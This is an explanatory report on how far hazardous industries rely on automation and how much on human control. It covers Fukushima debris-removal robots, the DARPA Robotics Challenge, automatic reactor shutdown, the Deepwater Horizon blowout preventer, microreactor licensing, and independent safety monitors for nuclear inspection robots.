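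According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026), engineers first moved the arm repeatedly through full-size copies of the opening and wrote programs from the movements that worked. In the plant, an operator uses a mouse to run these programs, checking the angle and speed of each joint. Camera pictures and a three-dimensional model show how close the arm is to its surroundings. The gap at the opening is only about 10 to 20 millimetres, so a tested program should be more repeatable than steering each joint by hand.

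The arm is more automated than the fishing rod, but it does not choose a task or plan its own response to an unfamiliar obstacle. It follows a recorded program of movements while a person supervises. Engineers found that the cameras could not withstand the whole planned radiation dose, so a second manipulator, with two arms, will replace them inside a sealed box outside the vessel. Tests showed that operators could bring the arm back to this box without a working camera, using the program and the model.

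The arm broke down before it entered the vessel. In tests before its move to the plant, TEPCO (2026) traced a communication error to water in a connector and sealed the connector. Then, in July, while the arm was still in its box, TEPCO found that the brake on one of its joints would not release. The brake locks whenever the power is off, as on many factory robots, but if a joint locked while the arm was bent inside the vessel, the arm might not fit back through the opening. If TEPCO could not recover the arm, it would consider cutting it away, which would take a long time.

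The arm will first clear a path with high-pressure water jets, cutting some of the rails and cables in its way. TEPCO also wants it to map the inside of the vessel before it collects several grams of debris, probably in early 2027. Around 880 tonnes remain in the plant, according to AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026), so the 0.9 grams recovered by October 2026 were about one part in a billion. Full-scale removal will not begin before 2037. The government and TEPCO still aim to finish decommissioning by 2051, according to The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026). Removing 880 tonnes in those 14 years would require averaging about 170 kilograms a day.

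At unit 3, TEPCO has used 95-gram drones about 10 centimetres square. The Japan News' *Inspection via Micro-Drones Begins at Fukushima No. 1* (2026) describes them as remotely operated and reports that equipment trouble delayed the inspection from December 2025 to March 2026. In 21 flights, they filmed damage inside the containment vessel. TEPCO concluded from the pictures that melted fuel had probably made a hole up to three metres wide in the bottom of the reactor, according to Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). If a drone this small failed inside, it would leave a much smaller obstacle than a 4.6-tonne arm would.

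### A stranded robot in the only way in

Most jobs inside the vessels happen only once, so software that learns from examples has few to train on, and engineers cannot estimate its failure rate from repeated runs of the same job. A mock-up helps with the parts of the route that somebody has already measured. TEPCO could copy the opening for its arm but not the deposits that stopped Scorpion, because nobody knew how they would behave under the robot's tracks.

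Operators also have to consider how a stuck robot would affect later missions. Suppose, as an invented example, that TEPCO plans ten missions through one opening, each with a 10 per cent chance of leaving a robot stuck. If a stuck robot doesn't affect later missions, nine of the ten will succeed on average. If the first stuck robot blocks the opening for all later missions, the average falls to about 5.9. An operator might therefore accept a slower robot that is easier to withdraw. Chiou and colleagues likewise warn that a robot disabled by radiation can block a path and hamper later exploration.

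Human operators drove every robot that TEPCO abandoned in 2015 and 2017, and nobody ran an autonomous robot along the same route for comparison. So these missions don't prove that people are less likely than software to get a robot stuck. But an operator can stop the robot at an unfamiliar object, ask an engineer about it and wait until the next day. A stationary robot goes on absorbing radiation, but it can usually wait for hours, unlike a car approaching a pedestrian. TEPCO's operators therefore had time to use their judgement and didn't need to react quickly.

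Remote control is much easier when the surroundings are intact, as in the removal of spent fuel from the pool of unit 2. The building did not have a hydrogen explosion, and workers practised with dummy fuel assemblies of nearly the same shape and weight as real ones. They adjust the crane by a few millimetres at a time and need less than an hour for each assembly. Jiji Press reported that they had moved 126 of the 615 assemblies when the work paused in autumn 2026. Engineers could also automate a repeated task like this more easily.

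### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The accident at Fukushima prompted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, to run a competition for disaster robots. The DARPA Robotics Challenge began with a simulated contest in 2013. Trials with real robots followed that December, and the finals took place in California in June 2015.

At the finals, 23 teams had an hour for each run through a mock disaster site. Each robot had to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble, and climb stairs. Each completed task earned one point. The robots ran without a power cable or a safety rope, and their operators could not see the course.

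DARPA deliberately degraded the communication link during the indoor tasks. A slow channel stayed open at 9,600 bits a second, a rate at which a one-megabyte photograph takes about 14 minutes to arrive. The fast channel, for pictures and other sensor data, worked only in short bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds. Delay had made it hard to land a military drone by hand. These gaps made it impractical to steer a walking robot continuously, so each robot had to balance and finish short movements by itself.

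Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, a South Korean robot called DRC-HUBO, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, followed by robots from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in just over 50 minutes and from Carnegie Mellon University in just over 55. A person could do the same jobs in a few minutes, and DARPA had told the teams about most of the tasks in advance. In a real accident, operators would know fewer of the tasks beforehand.

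Many of the robots fell, some while opening the door and others on the rubble or while getting out of the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon's robot fell in the doorway, got up and finished the course. Falls ended some other runs or delayed them while people helped the robot. DRC-HUBO could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees, which was more stable than walking. As at Fukushima, a mechanical design that avoided the difficult movement was at least as useful as more advanced control.

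The successful teams usually divided each task between the operator and the software. The operator marked the valve or door handle on the sensor image, the software planned how to reach it, and the operator checked the plan before the robot moved. Operators identified objects because software found this difficult, while the robot controlled its own balance because an operator could not do so over a broken link. Mistakes still happened. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology team blamed an operator's mistake for their robot's fall from the vehicle, because a driving controller was still running when the robot tried to get out. The finals are good evidence that shared control can work over a very poor connection, but no team ran the course both with and without an operator, so the results don't show how much the operator and the software each contributed.

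### Variable autonomy

Chiou and colleagues argue for variable autonomy, in which control can shift between the operator and the robot's software during a mission. For example, the software might drive the robot along a clear corridor while the operator studies a radiation reading, and the operator might take over to grasp an object. If the robot's connection to the operator became unreliable, the software could do more of the work.

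Their case rests on a five-day exercise with KHG in Germany, in which all the robots were teleoperated and had no autonomous functions. In the main mission, a trainee had to drive a robot to a mock-up room, open a door with a wire loop, cross a steep ramp and put a battery-sized "radioactive" object into a shielded container. A second robot followed to give another view. Three people each attempted the mission, taking about 65 minutes on average. Two needed help from a team member standing near the robot, where nobody could have stood in a real accident.

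This is reasonable evidence that teleoperation is tiring and that operators would welcome some help from software, but weak evidence for variable autonomy, which the exercise did not test. The three operators were robotics researchers learning to use unfamiliar equipment, and KHG's regular operators would probably have needed less help. Changing who is in control could also create the kind of confusion that contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown, especially if the software hands over control when the operator is already overloaded. A trial would need to compare fixed teleoperation with variable autonomy on the same course, and count mistaken changes of control as well as the time saved.

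KHG's staff told the researchers that they preferred simple robots and wanted new functions to be proven first. Chiou and colleagues report that emergency crews have sometimes steered robots by hand even when the robots had autonomous functions. The accident record for damaged plants therefore contains few autonomous failures partly because crews have seldom used autonomy there.

Japan is now paying for more automation, although it expects people to stay in charge. *The Decommissioning Research and Development Plan for FY2026* (2026), from the economy ministry (METI), lists a new project on robots with "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines in the physical world, for remote work in harsh environments. The project is due to run until fiscal year 2027. Another project is to combine autonomous monitoring with a remotely operated system for removing radioactive pipes, and under the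 plan this work should basically be done by remote control. If crews eventually remove hundreds of kilograms of debris, they will repeat many of the same movements and learn how often each one fails. Software could then take over routine cutting and carrying, while an operator still chooses what to cut next.

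## Automatic protection that acts without a person: reactor shutdown and blowout preventers

Nuclear operators manually steer robots through damaged reactor buildings, but they do not rely on a person to shut down a working reactor. If the reactor's power, pressure or temperature crosses a set limit, a protection system stops the chain reaction without anyone's approval. The system is fully autonomous for this one action, and it still works if its own power supply fails. The crew can also shut the reactor down, but regulators do not let designers assume that the crew will do so in time.

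### From a pressure reading to falling rods

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the fuel. Typically, four sensors measure the pressure in the cooling circuit, and each has its own electronic channel, which compares the reading with a limit. If a leak causes the readings in at least two of the four channels to fall below the limit, the system starts a rapid shutdown, called a reactor trip, by opening the circuit breakers that supply the latches. The latches release the rods, which fall into the core within a few seconds and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction.

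A power cut also releases the rods, because the latches need current to hold them. In a boiling water reactor, the rods enter from below, so they cannot fall into place. Instead, a loss of power opens valves, and stored pressure drives the rods up.

Requiring two channels to agree prevents one bad sensor from causing an unnecessary shutdown, which would waste output and put the cooling systems through a transient. The table compares different arrangements if each channel independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real emergency and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. These figures are invented.

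| Arrangement | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Four channels, any two | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

With four channels, technicians can also take one out of service for testing and still have three for the vote. But the figures hold only if the channels fail independently. In Hawley's account, the two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile in 2003, so their errors were not independent.

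A trip stops the chain reaction but not all the heat. Radioactive material in the fuel still gives off about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power just after shutdown, and more than 1 per cent an hour later. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 all tripped automatically when the earthquake struck. Their fuel melted because the tsunami then knocked out the power their cooling systems needed. A reactor is therefore safe only when it is both shut down and cooled, and cooling is much harder to guarantee than shutdown.

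### Half an hour without an operator

Designers automate the start of emergency cooling for the same reason. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, in its *Safety Reference Levels for Existing Reactors* (2014), requires safety functions to work automatically or by passive means, such as gravity, so that operators don't need to act in the first 30 minutes of an accident. Designers must justify any reliance on a person sooner than that. Britain's nuclear regulator uses about the same figure. The United States has no single figure, and an American Nuclear Society standard, ANS-58.8, gives shorter times that depend on the type of event. Some newer designs allow much more time. Westinghouse's AP1000, which stores cooling water above the reactor, is designed to need no operator action for 72 hours.

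The thirty-minute rule is a convention, and nobody has shown that a crew becomes reliable once that time has passed. It gives people time to read the alarms, work out what has happened and check one another's diagnosis. The rule limits only what designers may count on, so operators can still intervene earlier. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor tripped within seconds and the emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes later. The operators cut the flow because an instrument seemed to show too much water in the system. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if they had left the pumps alone.

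The nuclear industry keeps its robots under human control but can accept automatic reactor shutdown because the task is unusually suited to automation. Shutdown is one narrow action, and instruments can measure the conditions that require it, so no software has to recognise objects, as it must in an air defence battery. The reactor also has a known safe state, and an unnecessary shutdown seldom endangers anybody.

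The 1971 US general design criteria for nuclear plants require the protection system to be separate enough from the normal controls to keep working when they fail. The system must also go to a safe state if it loses power, and technicians must be able to test it while the reactor runs. Engineers apply some of the same ideas when they fit independent monitors to mobile robots. These ideas are harder to apply to road vehicles, because stopping in traffic can create a new danger.

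### How often a safety function fails

An automatic shutdown may go years without being needed, so a fault can stay hidden until an emergency or a test reveals it. For a single channel, engineers estimate the average probability of failure on demand as

λ × T / 2,

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices, and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a failure can happen at any point between tests and so stays hidden for half the interval on average.

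For a channel with one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. The channel would therefore fail in roughly one emergency out of 230. Monthly tests would reduce the probability to about 0.0004.

Suppose the designer instead adds a second identical channel, and either one can shut down the reactor. If the two always failed independently, both would be out of action in only about 0.00003 of emergencies. But identical channels share a design, a supplier, a room and often a maintenance crew, so one cause can disable both. Engineers call this common-cause failure and write β for the share of failures that hit both channels. The average probability becomes approximately

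((1 − β) × λ × T)² / 3 + β × λ × T / 2.

The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap. It is divided by three because the chance that both channels have failed grows with the square of the time since the last test. If β is 10 per cent, the first term is about 0.00002 and the second, which covers shared failures, is about 0.00044. Shared failures therefore make up 95 per cent of the total, which is a little under 0.0005.

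A third identical channel would hardly help, because the shared failures would disable it too. Halving β would almost halve the total. Designers can do this by using a different type of sensor for the second channel, or by having different people maintain it. Testing a single channel every month gives a slightly better result here than testing two channels once a year, but frequent tests take equipment out of service and give technicians more chances to leave it in the wrong state.

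The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had such a shared failure in February 1983. Its protection system correctly sent a trip signal, but both circuit breakers stayed closed. Opening either one would have released the rods. Poor maintenance had affected the same small part in each breaker. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later, which worked because the manual switch also operated a second mechanism in the breakers. The same fault had gone unnoticed three days earlier because an operator had tripped the reactor at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, later had plants connect the automatic signal to the second mechanism too.

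At Salem, an operator stepped in successfully when the automatic system failed, so people can be a useful backup even where a rule says not to rely on them. But the reactor was at low power, which gave the operator more time than a worse accident would have allowed.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling report says*. On the seabed, the well had a blowout preventer, a tall stack of devices that can close round the drillpipe. One of them, the blind shear ram, cuts through the pipe with blades and then seals the hole.

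The crew normally operated the preventer from panels on the rig. It also had an automatic emergency function, often called the deadman, which closed the blades if three things happened together: the preventer lost electrical power and communication from the rig, its two control pods lost contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig failed. The Chemical Safety Board, a US agency that investigates chemical accidents, explains in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) that a fire could cause all three by destroying the cables and the hydraulic line.

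These triggers were measurable, like a reactor's, but they came much later. A reactor trips when a reading leaves its normal range, whereas the deadman could act only after the rig had lost its links to the seabed. Until then, protection depended on the crew, who had misread a test and thought cement had sealed the bottom of the well.

In the board's simulation, oil and gas began to enter the well at about 8.51 p.m., and by 9.09 the flow was strong enough to show clearly. The crew closed the first seal at about 9.43. They had nearly an hour, well over the nuclear industry's 30 minutes, but the extra time did not help while they misunderstood the state of the well.

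An automatic trigger based on the flow itself might have acted sooner. But a false alarm does more harm at a well than at a reactor, because cutting the pipe can damage the ram. If a crew cuts pipe while trying to control a well, US rules require it to bring the whole preventer to the surface afterwards for inspection.

#### Two pods with hidden faults

The blue and yellow control pods each contained two computers, and any of the four should have been able to close the blades. In the blue pod, some wires were missing, broken or in the wrong place. The board believes this falsely indicated that power and communication from the rig had failed. The pod then ran on its 27-volt battery, monitoring the hydraulic pressure, until the battery went flat before the day of the accident.

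In the yellow pod, somebody had miswired the valve that sent high-pressure fluid to the blades. Either of the valve's two coils could open it, but the wiring error made them work against each other when both were on, which kept the valve shut. According to the board, the automatic function worked that night because of a second fault. One of the pod's computers probably had a dead 9-volt battery, so only one coil came on and the valve opened.

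The blades still did not seal the well, because the drillpipe had bent and part of it lay outside their reach. The board thinks the crew's response caused the bend. The first seal they closed had leaked, so at about 9.47 p.m. they closed a pipe ram, which grips the pipe and blocks the space around it. This stopped the flow, but above the ram the pressure inside the pipe was now far higher than the pressure outside it. No pipe is perfectly straight, and a large enough pressure difference pushes a slight curve further out until the pipe buckles.

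The first explosions followed at about 9.49. If the board is right, the automatic deadman function then partly cut the bent pipe and reopened a well that people had closed minutes earlier. That seal might not have lasted, since it relied on a pipe running up to a burning rig. But the deadman could not check whether the well was already closed or whether the pipe was in position.

#### Tests that could not find the faults

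The yellow pod's valve was miswired when it was assembled, so a random failure rate, such as one per million hours, would not describe it. The Chemical Safety Board found that both the manufacturer, Cameron, and the rig's owner, Transocean, had written test procedures that would have exposed the error by switching on both coils together. Transocean had probably rebuilt the valve on the rig, but investigators found no record that anyone had run the test.

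Crews operated the blind shear ram every week, but they could do so with a low-pressure function that used a different valve from the deadman's. Neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practice required them to test the deadman. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had warned that if the deadman's parts failed, "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed".

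Even a full test of the deadman might have missed the faults. If the crew cuts the power and hydraulic supply and the blades close, the test shows only that at least one of the four computers works. Investigators tested the yellow pod three times after the accident, and the blades closed in every test, with a delay in the first. Cameron's factory procedure tested each computer separately and switched off power and hydraulics in both orders, which would have revealed the blue pod's fault. In 2014 the board warned that the new industry standard still did not require separate tests. When a redundant system is tested only as a whole, all but one of its channels can fail unnoticed.

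According to Cameron's published figures, the blades also could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch drillpipe that the rig used at Macondo for all its work except on 20 April, a limit that no wiring test would reveal. Transocean's workaround was to cut thick pipe with a stronger ram first and then close the blind shear ram. The deadman could not carry out this sequence, so for most of the job the automatic protection depended on the crew to do it from the rig.

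Norwegian industry guidance, which the country's regulator cites in its rules, requires the functions that seal a well to fail less than once in 100 uses, but it sets no figure for cutting the pipe and sealing the well. The limit covers only what happens after somebody presses the button. The Chemical Safety Board says it is difficult to expect fewer than one failure in 100 once the person's response is included. By comparison, the single channel in the calculation above, tested only once a year, fails in about one in 230 emergencies.

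#### When did the blades close?

Official investigations disagree about whether the deadman worked on 20 April. The blades could also have closed on 22 April, when remotely operated vehicles triggered another emergency function while oil was pouring out. Video supports this later activation but does not show whether the blades had already partly closed. The board puts the buckling of the pipe in the first minutes of the blowout, whereas other investigations had assumed, according to Drilling Contractor, that it happened days later.

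Part of the dispute comes from faulty test equipment. In the first round of tests, investigators believed that the yellow pod's valve opened with both coils on. A second round, under a court order, showed that the switches worked the opposite way from what they had thought, so trying to turn on one coil turned on both. Several reports came out before these results. The board had the fullest data, although the court kept it out of the second round of tests and it had to work from the results. It calls closure on 20 April the most likely explanation but does not claim to have ruled out the others. It also cannot rule out that the weight of equipment above the preventer bent the pipe, because BP and Cameron did not supply the data it needed.

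The blades may have closed on 20 April, in which case the electronics worked by luck but the blades failed to cut through the pipe. If they first closed on 22 April, the automatic function failed to activate when the rig exploded. Better testing would address the failure to activate, but not the failed cut. In 2016 the US offshore regulator adopted a rule requiring equipment that moves the pipe into the path of the blades, which would help in either case.

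### Microreactors with no operator on site

Large reactors shut down automatically, without an operator, but a licensed crew still staffs the control room. The crew's wages add little to the price of power from a big plant. A microreactor, which produces 20 megawatts of electricity or less, spreads wages over far less output. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people. If each costs $200,000 a year, that post adds about $114 to every megawatt-hour from a one-megawatt reactor that always runs at full power, and about 10 cents at a plant of 1,100 megawatts. If the person on duty supervised 20 of the small reactors remotely, the added cost would fall below $6 per megawatt-hour.

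Developers therefore want to build standard reactors in factories, put them in places such as remote towns and military bases, and run them with few or no staff on site. They also want faster approval. The reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported a separate licensing rule whose backers called the traditional process slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

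On 1 May 2026, the NRC proposed a regulation called Part 57. Applicants could include design features and operating programmes for off-site or autonomous operation, according to the agency's summary, *Proposed Part 57*. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* gives the two main criteria a reactor would have to meet to qualify: a dose limit of 1 rem (10 millisieverts) at the site boundary in an accident, and no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material in the reactor.

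The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), divides reactors according to whether people are needed for safety. If a reactor stays within the dose limit without any operator action, the company can train its own operators and test them using an examination programme that the NRC has approved, and the operators need no medical examination. If the reactor needs even one operator action, the NRC licenses each operator individually and a doctor must certify that they are fit. In effect, the proposal extends the 30-minute rule to the whole accident and relaxes the staff requirements in return.

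It still leaves a role for the operator. US law requires a licence for anyone who works a reactor's controls, and the proposal lets even the less strictly licensed operators depart from the licence conditions in an emergency because, the NRC says, it "cannot predict every possible scenario". Responding to an unforeseen emergency is the kind of leftover task that Bainbridge described, and the operator might have had very little practice at it.

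Part 57 would also lift the ban on reactors automatically changing their output in response to outside signals, such as demand from the grid. The plant would need safeguards, such as automatic protection or an operator able to intervene at once. Rules on drugs, alcohol and fatigue could cover staff at a remote control station. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might be allowed to oversee a whole fleet. San Francisco's robotaxis showed what can happen when many machines need help at once. Reactors that truly need no operator would stay safe in such a case, but restarting them or answering calls from local emergency services could still require more people than the company had on duty.

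The NRC is still deciding how to regulate remote and autonomous operation. It asked for public comments by 15 June 2026, and a presidential order requires a final rule by 23 November. One of its commissioners told Congress in May that the agency had lost many of its most senior staff, just as it faces unfamiliar designs. According to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era of reactors*, no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the proposal came out. An applicant's claim that its reactor needs no operator will therefore rest on analysis and prototype tests, and on which accidents the analysis treats as credible.

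Factory assembly can also introduce errors like the miswired valve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a link inside the reactor that melts at a certain temperature and sets off a protective action. Nobody could inspect or test the link once the reactor was complete, so the proposal would apply drug, alcohol and fatigue rules to the people who assemble it. Such a link is simpler than an electronic channel and should fail less often. But if it had the same failure rate of one per million hours and stayed in place for 20 years without being tested, the formula would give an average probability of failure of nearly 0.09 instead of 0.0044. A developer could reduce that risk by testing other links from the same batch, or by adding a second device of a different kind that technicians can reach.

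## How nuclear and energy sites confine autonomous robots

Robots that inspect working nuclear sites have an easier task than those at Fukushima Daiichi, because the buildings are intact and a robot can repeat the same route for months. Autonomy is more practical there, but British safety-case work so far does not rely on autonomy to prevent harm. Engineers limit what the robot can do, for example with a switch that cuts its motors or a wall it cannot break, and let it run by itself within those limits.

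In *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?*, Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, describes how it uses a four-legged robot called Spot. After a three-day trial in 2021, Spot first completed inspection routes in a highly radioactive area in 2023/24. In 2025 operators controlled it from outside the site boundary. The company now plans to make such inspections routine. It stresses remote operation and does not say how much of any route Spot walked by itself, so its account is better evidence that robots can replace people in dangerous areas than that they can work autonomously.

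### From hazard analysis to permission

Suppose a site wants a small wheeled robot to photograph drums in a radioactive waste store every day. British nuclear law mostly sets goals, so no regulation lists the sensors the robot must carry. The company that holds the site licence must show that it has reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every reasonable safety measure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether it has done so.

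The company first compares the robot with other options, such as a fixed camera. It then lists what could go wrong with this task in this store, because analysing the robot alone is not enough. The list also has to cover moving, cleaning and repairing the robot. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) also reports a concern from workshops with ONR that a broken-down robot can bring people back into the hazard it was meant to keep them out of.

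Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, worked through the process for a hypothetical robot, with comments from ONR and Sellafield Ltd. The robot would survey a pond more than ten metres deep that holds spent nuclear fuel. It could splash contaminated water with its propellers, break down where nobody can retrieve it, or ignite hydrogen at the surface. They analysed one hazard in detail, a collision with the pond or its contents, and put the resulting radiation dose at less than 2 millisieverts. The size of the dose determines how reliable the protection has to be.

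The company next chooses a safety function for each hazard that needs one. It needs evidence that the developers followed a recognised standard at every stage, and a separate team has to check the finished software and its tests. The safety case uses all this to support its main claim, that the robot is adequately safe for the task. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a test result, a calculation or a document.

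At a workshop in September 2024, ONR and five other British regulatory and safety bodies discussed what evidence they would want for inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) lists tests in simulation and on real hardware, and proof that the safety system is independent of the AI and that operators can step in. It also calls for developers to state their assumptions. In the workshop's nuclear example, these were a detailed map of the inspection points, stable radiation levels and a charging station outside the room. If somebody rearranges the drums, the map is out of date and part of the safety case no longer holds.

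Bringing the robot into an existing building can count as a modification of the plant, which the site licence controls. Under its own procedures, the company grades each modification by the harm a mistake could do, and ONR can require its agreement for the more serious ones. Permission can also come in stages. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a 2023 report on a joint exercise with industry, recommends building up experience before giving an AI system more authority. In one sequence that participants suggested, the AI would learn from an operator, then work under the operator's supervision, and only then work alone.

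### Protection that does not trust the software

Anderson and Dennis set out two ways to prevent the collision. In the first, flexible whiskers surround the robot. When one touches a wall, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The whiskers work the same way whatever the software does, so the robot can use any software to navigate, including a neural network that nobody can fully explain.

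This approach is possible now because the guard is simple. Engineers know how switches and relays fail, can estimate how often they do, and can test the whole chain by pushing a whisker. But the software still has to be reasonably good, because if the guard operates too often, its parts wear out and operators may start to ignore it or switch it off. As with a human supervisor, the number of accidents depends on how many mistakes the software makes and what share of them get past the guard.

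If the software steers toward an obstacle once a week and the guard fails once in 1,000 times, the robot will have a collision about once every 19 years. If the software makes that mistake every day, the average time between collisions falls to less than three years.

ONR and the Environment Agency go further for systems whose failure could do serious harm. They recommend setting the AI's probability of failure to 1, because nobody has a sound way to justify a lower number. For a robot that makes one trip a day, the guard would then have to stop 365 dangerous approaches a year, and to keep collisions to one a century it could fail only once in 36,500 approaches. The assumption is deliberately harsh, since a robot that failed on every trip would be useless. Developers also get no credit in this part of the safety case for improving the AI.

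Participants in the same exercise applied this reasoning to robot arms in a glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. They decided that the most important change for autonomous operation was to replace the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand the arm's hardest possible blow. Using weaker arms was another option. Either way, engineers would only have to calculate a force, rather than predict what the software might do. Mulvana et al. (2024) have since drawn up a safety case for an early design of such a glovebox.

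### Making the autonomy part of the claim

In the second approach, the robot tries to avoid the collision, for example by steering away or reversing. A camera with a neural network and a separate conventional sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, both check for obstacles. If either detects one, a controller selects the robot's response using a fixed set of written rules. A timer stops the robot if the controller takes too long.

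Even here, Anderson and Dennis base their claim on the conventional sensor and the rules, so a regulator does not have to trust the neural network. Because the rules are explicit, a program called a model checker can search every combination of conditions for one in which the robot fails to respond. Nobody can check a neural network that interprets camera pictures this exhaustively.

Several pieces of evidence are still missing. The model checker is academic software that depends on Java, whereas a safety system normally uses a language and operating system designed for exact timing. Anderson and Dennis also knew of no checker that could prove, from the actual program, that the robot responds within a set time. They regard these as gaps in the tools and consider the method sound. Their view seems right for the rules, but better tools would not show whether the sensor detects a thin cable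 under water.

The regulator's view has softened a little since then. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) cites research that found no suitable way to assure an AI system whose failure would have significant consequences, but it adds that ONR now sees signs that a suitable overall design could make some systems containing AI demonstrably safe. Like the 2023 report, it is not a formal regulatory position. Its examples involve analysing images of welds and waste, not mobile robots.

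### How an independent safety monitor works

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety monitor for the AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled inspection robot. The robot navigates with standard software that runs on ROS, a widely used framework for connecting robot programs.

The monitor measures distance with a lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser light, and sends a stop signal if anything is within 5 centimetres. A small program between the navigation software and the wheels normally passes speed commands on unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them all with a speed of zero. The robot can move again once the stop signals end.

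A limit works only if the robot can stop within it. The distance a robot needs is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate).

Benjumea and colleagues do not give a stopping distance. The table is based on an assumed delay of 0.1 seconds between the measurement and the start of braking, and an assumed deceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Travel during the delay | Travel while braking | Total |
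|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 2 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 5 cm | 6 cm | 11 cm |
| 1 m/s | 10 cm | 25 cm | 35 cm |

On these assumptions, a 5-centimetre limit protects the robot only at speeds below about 0.3 metres a second, well below walking pace. A faster robot needs a wider limit, which may keep it out of narrow aisles. The limit also has to allow for the distance between the lidar and the robot's bumper, because the lidar measures from its own position.

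#### What the proofs and tests covered

Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to prove that whenever the monitor registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. The checker could not handle exact times, so the proof sets no deadline, and a robot that stopped ten minutes later would satisfy it. A second proof showed that a simplified model of the override program sends only zero-speed commands once it has received a stop request.

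They then had the robot visit three inspection points and return, first in a simulated nuclear waste store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the simulation, the navigation software brought the robot too close to walls and objects so often that the researchers had to adjust its settings, and the monitor still had to step in several times after that. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. They do not report how many times they tested this. If the robot stopped in 20 out of 20 tests, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

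#### How the monitor itself can fail

The prototype's monitor and navigation software share a lidar and a computer. If the lidar misses a glass panel, neither program can detect it, and a computer crash can disable both. Such common-cause failures also limit the protection that duplicate shutdown channels provide in a reactor. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say a final version should use separate computers and sensors.

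As described, the design also needs a working monitor to send the stop signal. If the monitor crashed, the wheels would keep receiving commands. By contrast, a reactor's control rods fall when the power fails. A robot could copy this by powering its wheels only while the monitor keeps sending an "all clear" signal.

Even a perfect stop may leave the robot, for example, beside a strong radiation source or across the only doorway. Benjumea and colleagues concede that a simple hardware switch could do everything their monitor now does. They chose software because they want later versions to take the robot back to the door, which a switch can't do. That would bring back the evidence problem, because the monitor would have to know where the robot is and find a clear path.

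### Thirty-five days in a fusion hall

The best public count of how often such a robot needs help comes from the Joint European Torus, a large fusion experiment near Oxford. Soon after its scientific operations ended, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) and the Oxford Robotics Institute let a Spot robot inspect the main hall from 21 February to 27 March 2024. UKAEA's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance* calls this a world first. The robot followed a stored map with 41 points, seven of them for inspection.

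According to *AutoInspect* (2024), the robot completed 81 missions and walked 15 kilometres in 19 and a half hours. People had to intervene 16 times. The research team classed ten interventions as minor, one as serious and five as fatal, the most severe class. A program that operators used to manage the robot caused all five fatal interventions, because it sometimes shut down all the robot's software when they reconnected to it. The team suspects that the same fault caused three fatal interventions in an earlier trial.

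The team reports six serious or fatal interventions in 840 hours of deployment, an average of one every 140 hours, but this includes time when the robot was not on a mission. Counting only mission time, the average is one every three and a quarter hours, or one for every 13 or 14 missions. Both figures are correct, but somebody planning a robot that walks all day should use the second.

The trial is good evidence that a robot can repeat a mapped route in a quiet building, and that its weak points may lie outside its navigation. It is much weaker evidence of how a robot would perform in crowded or changing buildings. No one can claim to have fixed the program until it completes another long trial without the same failures.

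### Explosive gas, deep water and power lines

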